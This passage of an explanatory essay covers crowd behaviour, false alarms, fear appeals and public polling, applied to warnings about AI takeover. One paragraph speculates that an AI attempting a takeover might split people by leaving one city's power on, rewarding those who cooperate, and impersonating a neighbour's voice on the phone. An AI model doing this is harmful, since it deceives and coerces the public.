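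One Hillsborough survivor said that people in the crush had stopped being supporters of a football team "and were just people". By contrast, a woman stuck in the crowd at an overcrowded beach party in Brighton, who had seen no danger in the incoming tide, felt as though everyone outside her own group of friends "were the enemy". In these interviews, the people who felt most in danger were generally the most cooperative, though they should have been the most competitive if threats turned people against one another.

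This evidence is only suggestive. The sample was small (21 people), and BPS Research Digest's *Emergencies inspire crowd cooperation, not panic* (2009) reports the researchers' cautions that less talkative survivors might have told a different story and that some of the events were more than two decades old. The team also measured unity and helpfulness from the same interviews, so someone who remembered the crowd fondly might have reported more of both.

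Drury's team found similar behavior after the London transport bombings of July 2005, when they gathered accounts from over 90 survivors. The University of Sussex reports that the team found no mass panic and little selfishness, even though most survivors were among strangers, feared they would die and doubted that they could get out. Survivors tied tourniquets and made bandages before the emergency services arrived. An experiment supports the causal part of the theory. In *Cooperation versus competition in a mass emergency evacuation*, by Drury, Cocking and colleagues, volunteers had to escape from a burning underground station in virtual reality. Those who faced a shared threat identified more with the crowd, though none of them were in physical danger.

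### Crushes, empty shelves and bank runs

People can hurt one another without panicking. In December 1979, about 8,000 people were waiting outside a Cincinnati arena for a concert by The Who, and the entrances could not handle so many at once. After the doors opened, about 25 people fell. Those nearby tried to form a human barrier around them, but people further back could not see what had happened and kept walking towards the doors, and 11 people died.

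Shortages arise in a similar way. Suppose a shop serves 1,000 households that each buy one pack of pasta every four weeks. It normally sells 250 packs a week and stocks 275 to be safe. Then a new virus appears in the news.

| What happens that week (invented figures) | Packs customers want | Packs short | Packs short with a limit of two per customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing unusual | 250 | 0 | 0 |
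| Five of the usual customers want 11 packs each | 300 | 25 | 0 |
| 125 extra households want one pack each | 375 | 100 | 100 |

The 125 households who buy one pack a little early cause four times the shortage that the five hoarders do, though the hoarders would make a better newspaper photograph. None of these households has done anything that looks unreasonable. A two-pack limit stops the hoarders but has no effect on the early buyers. The 100 customers who go home without pasta now have good reason to shop early next week.

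Britain before the first COVID-19 lockdown looked more like the last row than the middle one. *Preparing for a pandemic* (O'Connell, de Paula and Smith, 2021) used records from 17,093 households that scanned everything they bought. Spending on staples such as rice and canned food peaked on 14 March 2020, nine days before lockdown, at over 80 per cent above the same day in 2019. In the 30 product categories with the largest increases, households bought on average 44 per cent more over four weeks than a year earlier.

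The researchers then split that increase into how often households bought a product and how much they bought each time. On average, more frequent buying accounted for 70 per cent of it. For example, if purchases become 30 per cent more frequent and each is 10 per cent larger, demand rises by 43 per cent (1.3 × 1.1 = 1.43), mostly because of frequency. Most of the extra purchases came from households that would not normally have bought the product in those weeks but bought it once.

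Supermarkets limited purchases only in the last few days before lockdown, when demand was already falling. O'Connell and colleagues calculate that a limit of two items over the whole four weeks would have cut the average increase from 44 to 34 per cent, with a smaller reduction if shoppers had found ways round it. Appeals to behave responsibly would not have helped much either, because most shoppers were taking only slightly more than usual. Better-off households raised their purchases of these products by 54 per cent and the poorest group by 33 per cent, so poorer households built up smaller reserves.

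Calling this "panic buying" misrepresents what most shoppers did, but that doesn't mean everyone acted rationally. O'Connell and colleagues cite a laboratory supply-chain game in which players ordered far too much even though the rational reasons for stockpiling had been removed. Measures of panic can also mislead. CEPAR's *Consumer panic in the COVID-19 pandemic* ranks Australians first among 54 countries for the speed and scale of their panic buying in early 2020, but the ranking is based on Google searches, and some people may have searched for toilet paper because they had run out.

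A bank run follows the same logic with higher stakes. Suppose 1,000 savers have each put £1,000 in a bank, which keeps £200,000 in cash and has lent out the other £800,000. Its borrowers will repay in full over several years, but if the bank has to sell the loans today, it will get only half their value. Up to 200 savers can withdraw their money without harming the others. If 400 do, the bank must sell £400,000 of loans to raise the missing £200,000, which leaves £400,000 in loans for the other 600 savers, or 67p in the pound. A saver who expects a rush is therefore right to join it, even if she knows the bank was sound the day before. Governments usually deal with this by guaranteeing deposits, so that nobody has a reason to hurry.

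### Three Mile Island, 1979

On 28 March 1979 a reactor at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down. People living nearby could not detect the radiation themselves and depended on official statements, which conflicted. The plant operator's representatives did not tell residents, or even government officials, how serious the accident was. Clarke quotes them as saying they were trying to "ease the level of panic and concern".

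Two days later senior staff at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal body in charge of reactor safety, recommended an evacuation based on incomplete and partly wrong information. Pennsylvania's governor, Richard Thornburgh, instead advised everyone within 10 miles to stay indoors, and pregnant women and preschool children within 5 miles to leave. The commission's chairman said that he and the governor were "like a couple of blind men staggering around making decisions", according to a later article in The Washington Post. Meanwhile a hydrogen bubble inside the reactor raised fears of a much larger release, and officials drew up plans to evacuate almost a third of a million people but never ordered them to leave.

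Thornburgh advised only a few thousand people to leave, but roughly 144,000 did, about 40 per cent of those living within 15 miles. Researchers now call people outside the official zone who leave anyway an *evacuation shadow*.

ETHW's *Panic at Three Mile Island* describes people living near the plant as "panic-stricken residents". The radiation figures seem to support the idea that they overreacted. People within five miles received an average dose of about 9 millirems. Someone standing unprotected at the plant's boundary throughout the accident would have received at most 100 millirems, roughly what people get from natural sources in a year. Government scientists projected one extra cancer death among the more than two million people within 50 miles.

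But nobody had those figures at the time. Power Magazine's *The Communications Failures Lessons of Three Mile Island* reports that when engineers later ran the same conditions through a simulator of the plant, it produced a total core meltdown. It says that nothing much happened to people's health, "but awful things almost happened". A family that left for the weekend had to pay for petrol and impose on relatives, but the trip might have saved their lives if the accident had gone as it did in the simulation.

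The advice also gave people outside the zone a reason to leave. If the air might harm a four-year-old five miles away, a mother six miles away with a six-year-old could reasonably wonder how the authorities had chosen the distance and age limits. Officials had contradicted one another for two days, so they were in a poor position to reassure her.

The way people left does not look like panic either. Lorraine Houser, an evacuee interviewed by the Philadelphia television station 6abc, recalled no hysteria and had mostly worried about what to tell her daughter. In Middletown, three miles from the plant, about a third of the 10,000 residents left, although the town had no emergency plan. Houser was recalling events decades later, and some people elsewhere may have been less calm. But panic here means disregarding other people, and parents who drive their children to relatives are doing nearly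 the opposite.

Prudent households can still get in one another's way. If the reactor had released much more radiation that weekend, the cars of 144,000 people might have blocked the roads that pregnant women and families close to the plant needed. As in Cincinnati, the drivers would not have been able to see what was happening in front of them.

### When officials fear the public

*Elite panic* is officials' fear of public disorder, which leads them to withhold information or overreact. Clarke and Chess (2008), in *Elites and Panic*, based the idea partly on their research into the 2001 anthrax attacks, when someone posted letters containing the bacteria to American journalists and politicians. They argue that discussions of panic almost always concern ordinary people, and propose that elites can fear panic, cause it, or panic themselves. Three Mile Island can illustrate all three. The company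 kept quiet because it feared panic, contradictory statements alarmed people, and regulators came close to evacuating a region on bad information. In the abstract, Clarke and Chess describe their argument as "evocative, not definitive", since it illustrates the pattern without showing how common it is.

In the first weeks of COVID-19, the CDC, the US national public health agency, told Americans to prepare for the worst. Chicago's mayor, Lori Lightfoot, then urged people to go about their normal lives. According to Palladium's *The Myth of Panic* (2021), she did not want to suggest "that there's a reason for them to be fearful". New York's mayor, Bill de Blasio, gave similar advice and later said that he had wanted to avoid panic. Some of this was ordinary uncertainty about a new disease, but de Blasio was describing a decision about what the public could handle.

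*Fear of Fear* (2003), a column on risk communication, uses the phrase "panic panic" for the alarm officials feel when they wrongly think the public is about to lose control. A note added in January 2005 says that officials and experts who knew the Indian Ocean tsunami might be coming decided not to warn people, for fear of panic. That was probably not the only reason. Press reports from Thailand also mentioned officials' worry that a false alarm would hurt the tourist season, and many places had no system for getting a warning to the beach.

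Clarke argues against withholding information to prevent panic, because the evidence shows that people rarely panic. Withholding it can also do harm. People in the Kentucky nightclub died because they felt too little urgency, and officials who are caught giving false reassurance lose the public's trust. The US Army said that no chemicals could escape while it destroyed its stockpile of chemical weapons, but mustard gas and sarin did escape. Clarke worries that people living nearby may now ignore the Army when they most need to believe it.

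The strongest counterargument comes from bank runs and shortages rather than stampedes. A finance minister who announces that a bank might fail can make it fail, even if every saver behaves sensibly. But secrecy is still a poor solution, because rumours of trouble also start runs. A minister who announces a deposit guarantee along with the problem removes the reason to run. Officials who have no such remedy face a real dilemma about whether to warn the public, and research on how calmly people leave burning buildings does not resolve it.

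### Is the "panic myth" overstated?

In Drury's study, 11 of the 21 survivors said there had been mass panic, which suggests the idea doesn't come only from Hollywood.

Ma (2011), a safety researcher at Oklahoma State University, argues that whether panic is rare depends on how it is defined. He writes that panic, defined as disorganisation due to fear, appears throughout major crowd disasters and helps to cause them. His evidence includes 48 stampedes at schools and colleges in China. American research has rarely covered such stampedes, or China. A narrower definition can be just as convenient as Ma's, because researchers who count only irrational, selfish and wildly uncontrolled flight as panic will rarely find any, and that result shows little about how dangerous a frightened crowd can be.

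Drury and colleagues reply by looking at what their interviewees meant by "panic". When asked, people who had used the word but also described collective calm denied that there had been mass panic, said only one or two individuals had panicked, or distinguished feeling panic from acting on it. Many had heard screaming but seen no loss of control. This reply is reasonable, but it doesn't explain all the reports. Five of the nine people who had felt no unity with the crowd spoke of mass panic, and one of them described people barging past her.

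Other defenders add that the label "panic" does harm. At a football match in Accra in 2001, police fired tear gas into the crowd while most of the exits were locked, and more than 120 people died. Clarke points out that calling this a panic draws attention away from the police and the locks. This is a good reason to investigate the exits first, but it doesn't show that nobody in the stadium panicked. Quarantelli raised the possibility that sociologists would drop the word as a technical term. More than two decades later, Aguirre (2025), in *Panic Flight in the Social Sciences of Disasters*, was still reviewing the difficulties in applying it to evacuations.

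Much of this dispute is about vocabulary. Ma and Drury could agree that fear spreads through crowds, that some people push, and that pushing can be deadly in bad buildings. They differ more sharply over how frightened people behave when they have room to move. The evidence on that question favors Drury, since survivors of many kinds of disaster have described the same orderly behavior. The evidence is weakest for very dense crowds and for countries that disaster researchers have rarely visited.

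### Where a machine takeover falls outside the evidence

People could escape most of the emergencies in this research. They might not be able to escape a takeover, which could mean that fewer would flee. Quarantelli notes that people run when they think they can still get away, but that miners in a collapsed pit and sailors in a sunken submarine do not panic, because they see no way out. In Clarke's summary of John Hersey's *Hiroshima*, resignation and depression were more common than panic after the atomic bomb. But people who heard that machines were seizing control might disagree about whether any place was safe. Some might decide to drive to a cabin without an internet connection, and if enough of them did, the roads would look like those around Three Mile Island.

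A takeover might also go on indefinitely, whereas the cooperation that Drury's interviewees described lasted for minutes or hours. The pandemic is a longer test. Social Science Space's *Looking at Emergencies and Disasters During COVID* argues that the media exaggerated selfish behavior and that most people kept to the restrictions, though its claim covers only the first phases. But long emergencies can divide people. Sociologists call a place a *corrosive community* when a lingering danger, such as contaminated land, leaves residents suspicious of one another and fighting over who is to blame. They contrast this with the generosity that often follows a flood.

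The third difference is a deliberate adversary that can adapt. The London bombings of 2005 were deliberate too, but the bombs couldn't respond when survivors helped one another. In Drury's theory, a crowd draws together when an outside force threatens everyone in it alike. An AI system trying to prevent this could treat people differently, for example by leaving one city's electricity on or offering protection to those who cooperated. It might also imitate a neighbour's voice on the telephone, so that asking for help became risky. Survivors of the emergencies in this research had no reason to doubt that the person calling for help was human.

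## Why warnings so often end in complacency or inaction

Mass panic is rare after a warning, but people often do nothing. Some doubt the warning because earlier ones came to nothing. Others believe it but see nothing useful they could do, or have more pressing worries, such as a sick parent or the rent. These groups would need different things before they acted.

### Crying wolf

Carnation, Washington, lies downstream of a dam whose warning sirens have repeatedly gone off by mistake. One resident told Nautilus that if she heard the siren now, she would wait to see if it was real, because "I just don't trust it anymore." Each time, the mayor drives to the evacuation site on high ground and finds nobody else there.

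A *false alarm effect* occurs when people respond less to a warning because earlier ones did not come true. The Israeli psychologist Shlomo Breznitz studied it in the laboratory for his book *Cry Wolf* (1984). He told volunteers to expect an electric shock and gave them a series of warnings over the three minutes before it was due. In some experiments they could protect themselves, and most of those who did so acted as soon as the first warning began. When Breznitz cancelled one shock and then announced a similar one, people generally reacted with less fear the second time.

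This is good evidence that false alarms can dull fear, but the conditions were unusually favorable to the effect because the second warning came from the same experimenter, about the same danger, soon after the first. In ordinary life, the next warning may come years later and from somebody else.

Tornadoes offer a more realistic test because American forecasters issue many warnings and about three-quarters of them are false alarms. The share of warnings that are false alarms, called the *false alarm ratio*, varies from place to place. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared tornadoes across the United States between 1986 and 2004. Other things being equal, a one-standard-deviation increase in the local ratio raised expected deaths by 12 to 29 per cent and injuries by 14 to 32 per cent. These effects are large, but the study counted casualties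 and could not observe whether people had ignored the warnings.

In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) telephoned 804 residents of counties where a tornado or a tornado warning had occurred within the past month. People in counties with higher false alarm ratios were less likely to have sheltered. If 60 per cent of the people who either sheltered or did nothing in one county had sheltered, the study's estimate implies that about 48 per cent would have in an otherwise similar county with a ratio ten percentage points higher.

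Oddly, these people did not seem to know how often their warnings were false. On a scale from 1 (never) to 10 (all the time), 65 per cent rated the frequency of false alarms in their area as 1 or 2, though in most of the areas more than half of the warnings had been false. People's own ratings also did not predict whether they took shelter. Perhaps residents learn from experience without keeping count, and stop going down to the cellar after several false alarms. Or perhaps something else about those counties explains the difference. Only 11 per cent of the people sampled took part, and Trainor and colleagues urge significant caution about the finding.

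In a larger study, *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019), Lim, Liu and Egnoto surveyed 4,162 people in the southeastern United States and found that a county's actual false alarm ratio did not predict whether people took protective action. Respondents who thought false alarms were more common were, if anything, more likely to act. Demuth, Lazrus and Morss describe the research on tornadoes as mixed, and cite an experiment by Lindell and others that found no effect of false alarms on people's intention to shelter.

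Part of the disagreement comes from what the studies measured. They variously looked at fear in a laboratory, deaths in a county, whether people remembered taking shelter, and what people said they would do, and an effect on one need not carry over to the others. People also interpret false alarms differently. When Trainor's team asked what a false alarm was, 41 per cent described a reasonable warning about a storm that then changed course or weakened. Another 35 per cent described a warning that had no good reason behind it, and one of them said of the forecasters that "they lied to us". Someone in the first group has little reason to distrust the next warning. There is probably a modest false alarm effect that depends on why people think the warning was wrong.

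### Why good warnings are often false

In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015), 354 students each managed a town's roads for 60 imaginary winter nights. Salting the roads cost $1,000 a night, and failing to salt on a night that froze cost $5,000. A computer program advised most of the students to salt whenever the chance of freezing passed a threshold. The researchers controlled the number of false alarms by giving different groups different thresholds.

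| Chance of freezing at which the program advised salt | Nights it advised salt | False alarms | Freezing nights it missed (of 18) | Trust in the forecasts (1 to 6) | Decisions that matched the advice, relative to students who got none |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 38 | 0 | 2.33 | 1.05 |
| 20% | 45 | 29 | 2 | 2.63 | 1.16 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 | 6 | 2.74 | 1.17 |
| 40% | 15 | 8 | 11 | 2.76 | 1.00 |

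A figure of 1.00 in the last column means the advice made no difference. Students trusted the program least when it gave the most false alarms, as the fable would suggest. But they also ignored the program with the fewest false alarms, probably because it missed 11 of the 18 freezing nights. InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* describes the effect of false alarms as significant but moderate in size.

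Since salt cost a fifth as much as the penalty, the best policy was to salt whenever the chance of freezing was at least 20 per cent. A program that followed this policy perfectly was wrong on 29 of the 45 nights when it advised salting. The same arithmetic applies to any danger that costs far more than the precaution against it. If evacuating a town costs a hundredth of what a dam failure would cost, evacuation is worthwhile at a 1 per cent risk, and 99 of every 100 evacuations ordered at that risk will turn out to be unnecessary. A sensible system for warning about rare catastrophes therefore looks incompetent to people who judge it only by what happened.

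Raising the threshold for warnings can reduce false alarms, but it also means missing more real events. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*, American forecasters began to demand stronger evidence before issuing tornado warnings, and the share of tornadoes they warned about fell from 75 to 58 per cent. In the road-salting game, students followed the advice of the program with the 20 per cent threshold more closely when it also gave the chance of freezing (1.20 rather than 1.11), while raising the threshold from 20 to 30 per cent made no significant difference.

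Stating a probability can also discourage people from acting. In an earlier version of the game, when the chance of freezing was around 20 per cent and salting was just worthwhile, students who saw the probability salted less often than students who saw only the temperature. Apparently, 20 per cent seemed too low to bother with. That is a problem for anyone who tells the public that AI has a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone and expects them to treat it as an emergency.

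### An earthquake forecast with a date

A series of great earthquakes struck near New Madrid, Missouri, in 1811 and 1812, and seismologists expect more there eventually. Iben Browning, a business consultant with a doctorate in zoology, forecast one for the first days of December 1990. He put the chance at 50 per cent and thought unusually strong tidal forces in the Earth's crust would set it off. Nearly all seismologists rejected the idea.

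*Responses to Iben Browning's Prediction of a 1990 New Madrid, Missouri, Earthquake* (Spence, Herrmann and colleagues, 1993), a US Geological Survey report, describes how people reacted to the prediction. Missouri homeowners paid nearly $22 million to add earthquake cover to their insurance. A Red Cross chapter near St Louis almost ran out of its 230,000 preparedness guides, and school closures kept up to 40,000 pupils at home on 3 December. About 30 television and radio vans waited in the small town of New Madrid. The predicted earthquake did not happen, and no earthquake anywhere in the world reached magnitude 6 between 25 November and 10 December.

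Indiana University Media School's *How the media covered the "earthquake"* describes how headlines about an earthquake forecast made the public react, and how those reactions led to more headlines, even though the same newspapers quoted experts who called the forecast bunk.

John Farley, a sociologist at Southern Illinois University, surveyed people in St Louis and two towns closer to the fault before and after the date (Southeast Missourian, 1998). In October 1990, 51 per cent of 582 people thought a damaging earthquake very likely within 10 to 15 years. By February 1991 the figure had fallen to 34.6 per cent. Two years later, fewer than 11 per cent of people in the St Louis area were very concerned about the risk, compared with a quarter of those in Sikeston, near New Madrid.

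The failure of Browning's forecast gave people no reason to lower their estimates of the earthquake risk over the next 10 to 15 years. He had claimed to know the week, using a method that seismologists rejected, and the fault was as dangerous in February as it had been in October. The fall in those estimates therefore looks like a false alarm effect, in which the failure of a bad warning damaged belief in a well-founded one. But Farley's first survey took place near the height of the publicity, and a year after a widely televised earthquake had struck the San Francisco area. Without a survey from a quiet year, it's impossible to tell whether people had become complacent or had only gone back to what they thought before Browning.

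People's behavior followed a similar course. State Farm, an insurance company, received about 2,000 applications a day for earthquake cover in Missouri before the predicted date and about 50 a day afterwards. Local officials told the Southeast Missourian that many households had let their emergency supplies deteriorate, but they thought that cities and counties were better prepared in 1998 than in 1990. The forecast did more lasting good where it had led to rules, such as the state law requiring earthquake drills in schools in high-risk areas and the stricter building rules for new schools.

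### Y2K, and the precaution that hides its own success

In the 1990s engineers warned that computers might fail on 1 January 2000 because many programs stored only the last two digits of the year and might read 2000 as 1900. Governments and companies spent years finding and correcting the faults, and most estimates put the cost in the hundreds of billions of dollars. When the day came, little went wrong. The US military lost access to some satellite images for a few days, and a hospital laboratory in Sheffield, England, sent more than 150 pregnant women wrong Down's syndrome screening results because its computer had miscalculated their ages.

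Many people concluded that the Y2K problem had been a hoax. Their best argument was that countries such as Italy and South Korea had prepared much less than the United States and Britain and had suffered little more. Defenders of the repair work replied that those countries depended less on old, custom-built software and received programs that American companies had already corrected. A US Senate committee sided with the defenders in its final report, *Y2K Aftermath: Crisis Averted* (2000).

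Programmers had good evidence that the Y2K bug was a real danger, since they had found programs that failed when they set the clock forward. But the public saw only a quiet New Year, which is what they would have seen whether the repairs prevented a disaster or none was coming. Some of the money was probably wasted, but we can't tell how much from the quiet New Year. People who work to prevent an AI takeover face the same difficulty, because their success would look like a false alarm to anyone who had not seen the work.

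### Fear without a remedy

A *fear appeal* is a message that tries to change behavior by frightening people, such as a photograph of a diseased lung on a cigarette packet. Kim Witte's *Putting the Fear Back into Fear Appeals* (1992) set out the *extended parallel process model* to explain why such messages work only sometimes.

In Witte's model, people who hear a frightening message first judge how severe the threat is and how likely it is to affect them. If it seems minor or unlikely to affect them, they stop thinking about the message. Otherwise, they become afraid and judge their efficacy. *Response efficacy* is the belief that the recommended action works, and *self-efficacy* is the belief that one can carry it out. A smoker may be sure that quitting prevents cancer but also sure that he will never manage to quit.

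Frightened people who are confident in a remedy try to control the danger, as when a smoker calls a helpline. Those who see no workable remedy try to control their fear instead, by avoiding the subject, joking about it, deciding the experts are exaggerating, or resenting whoever frightened them. On this account, making a threat more frightening helps only while people's confidence in the remedy is at least as strong as their fear, and after that it produces more denial.

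The largest test of such ideas is *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum and colleagues, 2015), a meta-analysis that combined results from 248 groups with more than 27,000 participants in all. It compared people who received a fear appeal with people who received a milder message or none. The average effect on attitudes, intentions and behavior was 0.29 standard deviations, so the typical person who received the frightening message scored higher than about 61 per cent of the comparison group (50 per cent would mean no effect). The average effect was 0.43 for messages that told people they could take effective action and 0.21 for messages that did not.

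These results support Witte's claim that fear appeals work better when people believe they can act effectively (efficacy), but not the claim that they backfire without that belief. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no conditions in which fear appeals backfired, and even messages that offered no reassurance worked a little. *Threatening Communication* (2013), a smaller meta-analysis by Peters, Ruiter and Kok, used stricter inclusion criteria and found that threats changed behavior only when efficacy was high, which fits Witte's model better. It included few experiments, so whether fear appeals can backfire remains open.

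The lower figure of 0.21 is probably too hopeful for takeover forecasts. Most fear appeals concern health, where people usually know the remedy even when the message omits it, as smokers know they can quit. A reader who learns from a post on X that AI may kill her children can't fill in the missing advice. Some of the forecasts also lower response efficacy directly. SmarterArticles reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend, wrote in September 2026 that the company did not yet have a plan for doing this with systems far more capable than people. He was being honest, but readers learned that even the specialists had no remedy.

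New Madrid in 1990 shows that giving frightened people practical things to do can calm them. Virginia Carlson, who ran the town's historical museum, told the Los Angeles Times (1990) that visitors had been "just hysterical" in September, and that people calmed down after officials began holding seminars on how to prepare for an earthquake. The seminars gave worried residents jobs they could finish in an afternoon, such as fixing a water heater to the wall, though they may also have calmed people by telling them what seismologists thought of Iben Browning's earthquake prediction.

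A household can secure its own water heater, but the equivalent for AI would have to be political, and a letter to a politician achieves something only if many other people write too. A person may therefore have high self-efficacy (she can easily write the letter) but low response efficacy (she thinks it won't matter). She may be wrong not to write, but she isn't denying the danger. Tannenbaum and colleagues found that fear appeals worked better for actions people take once than for those they must repeat, so a frightening forecast is more likely to get people to sign a petition than to attend meetings for years.

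### Other things to worry about

People can believe in a danger, know what to do about it and still give their time to something else. The psychologist Elke Weber argues that people have a *finite pool of worry*, so as they worry more about one thing, they worry less about others. Her article *Experience-Based and Description-Based Perceptions of Long-Term Risk* (2006) uses this idea to help explain why climate change caused so little alarm, and cites research on Argentine farmers whose concern about political risks fell as their concern about the weather rose.

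The COVID-19 pandemic was a much larger test, since a new danger suddenly occupied nearly everyone. *Effect of "Finite Pool of Worry" and COVID-19 on UK Climate Change Perceptions* (Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues, 2021) reports that concern about climate change did not fall among more than 1,800 people in Britain surveyed in 2019 and again in June 2020. *Examining Evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry and Finite Pool of Attention Hypotheses* (Sisco and colleagues, 2023) suggests that people's attention is limited, rather than their worry. As people paid more attention to the pandemic, they paid less to climate change, but they did not report being less worried about it.

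If attention is the scarcer resource, polls can easily show worry that people's behavior doesn't reflect. A pollster who asks about AI draws attention to it for a few seconds, and the respondent reports a sincere worry that she had not thought about all week. She can also call ten problems serious, but she can put only one first. If every voter in a country thought AI takeover the third most serious problem, it would score 100 per cent in a poll about serious problems and zero in a poll about the most important problem. A politician who wanted those votes would have good reason to campaign on other issues, such as hospitals.

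*Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), by the economist Anthony Downs, divides the rise and fall of public attention to a problem into five stages, which he called the *issue-attention cycle*. In the first stage the problem exists, and experts may be worried, but the public pays little attention. Then a dramatic event alarms people, who feel confident that society can solve the problem if it tries. In the third stage they realize how much money a solution would take, or what habits they would have to give up. Interest then declines as some people become discouraged, others get bored, and others feel too threatened to keep thinking about it. Finally the problem leaves the centre of attention, though it may return from time to time, and the agencies and laws created in the second stage usually keep working.

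The New Madrid forecast went through most of this cycle in about a year, and the school drills are an example of what remains in the last stage. Downs thought a problem was likely to follow this course if most people did not suffer from it much, if the arrangements that caused it also benefited a majority or a powerful minority, and if it was not exciting or had stopped being so. AI takeover meets the first two conditions, since nobody has suffered from one and hundreds of millions of people find chatbots useful. It is far more exciting than most problems, which should keep it in the news for longer, but as much for entertainment as for policy.

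Downs's cycle describes a handful of American examples and doesn't predict how long any stage lasts. Concern about the environment, his main case, returned repeatedly in the following decades and produced much more than a few agencies. A drop in news coverage is therefore poor evidence that a cause is finished.

### How fear of nuclear war became a campaign

The American nuclear freeze movement of the early 1980s is the best evidence that fear of a remote catastrophe can move large numbers of people to act. Americans had lived with the danger of nuclear war since the 1950s, but few campaigned about it during most of the 1970s. In 1980 Randall Forsberg, a defence researcher, wrote a short *Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race*, in which she asked the United States and the Soviet Union to simultaneously stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons.

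In autumn 1980, voters in part of western Massachusetts approved a nuclear weapons freeze in a local ballot. In March 1982 more than 150 town meetings in Vermont endorsed the freeze, and in June up to a million people marched in New York, one of the largest demonstrations in American history. Voters backed the freeze in nine of the ten states that held referendums on it that year. The House passed a freeze resolution in May 1983 by 278 votes to 149, but the Senate rejected one later that year.

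The nuclear freeze campaign deliberately frightened the public. Doctors toured the country describing what a single bomb would do to the city they were speaking in. But their audiences then heard a one-sentence demand and learned how to support it that week, by collecting signatures or putting a motion to a town meeting. The demand applied to both the United States and the Soviet Union, so supporters could answer the objection that it would leave the country defenceless. Village votes in Vermont could not stop a missile, but people could see the motions pass, and newspapers counted the villages that passed them.

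The movement could also draw on churches, peace groups and professional associations, which already had members, offices and mailing lists. The government also provoked people. President Reagan was increasing military spending, and officials were talking as if a nuclear war might be survivable. One of them, T. K. Jones, told the journalist Robert Scheer that people could live through it by digging a hole and covering it with doors and earth. Federal planners wanted cities to prepare for evacuation to the countryside, and some cities refused. In Witte's terms, the government had offered a remedy that many people did not believe would work, and they turned to a political remedy instead of to denial.

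The political scientist David Meyer gives most weight to political circumstances like these in *A Winter of Discontent* (1990). He argues that protesters are always present but find a mass audience when government policy becomes alarming and respected insiders publicly disagree with it. His argument also helps explain the movement's decline. After 1983 politicians in Congress adopted milder versions of the demand, Reagan spoke more warmly about arms control, and in 1984 he won 49 of the 50 states. Neither superpower adopted the freeze. Historians still disagree about how far the movement pushed Reagan towards the treaty he signed in 1987.

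AI campaigners have some of the same advantages as the nuclear freeze movement of 1982. Prominent insiders agree with them, and bills to pause development give them a simple demand. But their protests have been tiny by comparison, and two differences may help explain why. By 1982 the public had seen film of Hiroshima, so nobody had to argue that nuclear weapons could destroy a city. And a freeze would have taken nothing away from ordinary Americans, while a limit on AI would affect something many of them use every day.

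### Have AI forecasts already cried wolf?

Takeover forecasts have repeatedly reached a mass audience since 2014, and no takeover has followed, yet polls suggest that public concern about AI has grown. The share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37 per cent in 2021 to 52 per cent by mid-2026, according to Pew figures cited by SmarterArticles. This is weak evidence against a false alarm effect, in which failed warnings make people less likely to believe later ones. People may be worried about their jobs rather than a takeover, and belief in the danger might have risen faster without the earlier forecasts. No published study seems to have tested for this effect in warnings about AI takeover.

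One reason to expect people to lose only a little trust in these forecasts when nothing happens is that most of them can't plainly fail. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* gave no date, and neither did the 2023 statement about extinction, so a person who heard them has learned very little from the fact that nothing has happened yet. But nobody can confirm such forecasts in advance either, and a warning without a date gives people no reason to act this year rather than next.

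Forecasts with dates can fail, but people notice only if they were paying attention to the forecast. In November 2014 Elon Musk wrote, in a comment that soon disappeared from the website Edge, that there was a risk of "something seriously dangerous happening" within five years, or ten at most. The ten years ended in 2024 with hardly any comment. The scenario *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2025) drew far more attention, and in one of its two endings AI kills nearly everyone in 2030. Kokotajlo and colleagues have since revised their dates, as forecasters should when they learn more, but sceptics can present any revision as a prophet postponing the end of the world.

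The more confidently a forecaster predicted disaster, the more a quiet year should damage his credibility. SmarterArticles quotes Hubinger as putting the chance at more than 10 per cent within a decade. Suppose a listener in 2026 thinks it equally likely that the right figure is 10 per cent or a sceptic's zero. If 2036 arrives safely, she should still think there is about a 47 per cent chance that the higher figure was right, because a safe outcome was likely under either estimate (0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 for the higher figure, against 0.5 for the sceptic's). If Hubinger had said 95 per cent, the same outcome should reduce her confidence in his estimate to about 5 per cent. In practice she may not draw the distinction. Headlines tend to include the word "extinction" but omit the number, and someone who remembers only that a researcher said AI would kill everyone will think he was simply wrong.

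Jacob Coxon's forecast may face this test first, because he wrote that AI "could" kill everyone by the end of the decade. The word "could" means that his forecast would not be disproved if this didn't happen. The same was true of Browning's 50 per cent forecast, but few people in Missouri seem to have given him credit for allowing an equal chance that no earthquake would come. Trainor's interviews suggest that the explanation people accept will matter. If no disaster has happened by 2030, those who think the insiders gave an honest warning in uncertain conditions may forgive them, while those who already suspect marketing will take it as proof. If governments have restricted AI by then, both groups will also have to decide whether the restrictions prevented a disaster, and the lack of one won't settle that question any more than it did in January 2000.

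## What surveys and experiments find about fear of AI takeover

In three polls, pollsters asked Americans different questions about the threat AI poses to humanity, so the higher figures in the later polls don't show that fear rose. In October 2025, 53 per cent thought it likely that AI would destroy humanity. In mid-September 2026, 63 per cent saw at least a moderate risk that it could, and at the end of that month 73 per cent were concerned about a threat to human survival.

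### What the pollsters asked

The October Yahoo/YouGov survey (2025) asked 1,770 adults how likely the outcome was. Politico's pollster, Public First, asked 2,064 adults to rate the risk on a scale. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17 per cent chose "almost certain", 20 per cent a significant risk and 26 per cent a moderate one. Landymore reports that 22 per cent saw a very small risk or none. The Quinnipiac University Poll asked how concerned people were that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival"; 38 per cent were very concerned and 35 per cent somewhat concerned.

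Suppose a woman agrees with Geoffrey Hinton that there is about a 10 per cent chance of AI killing everyone. She would probably tell Yahoo/YouGov that this was unlikely, Public First that the risk was moderate, and Quinnipiac that she was very concerned. Yahoo/YouGov's 53 per cent would then exclude her and the other two polls' figures would include her, although she held the same opinion each time.

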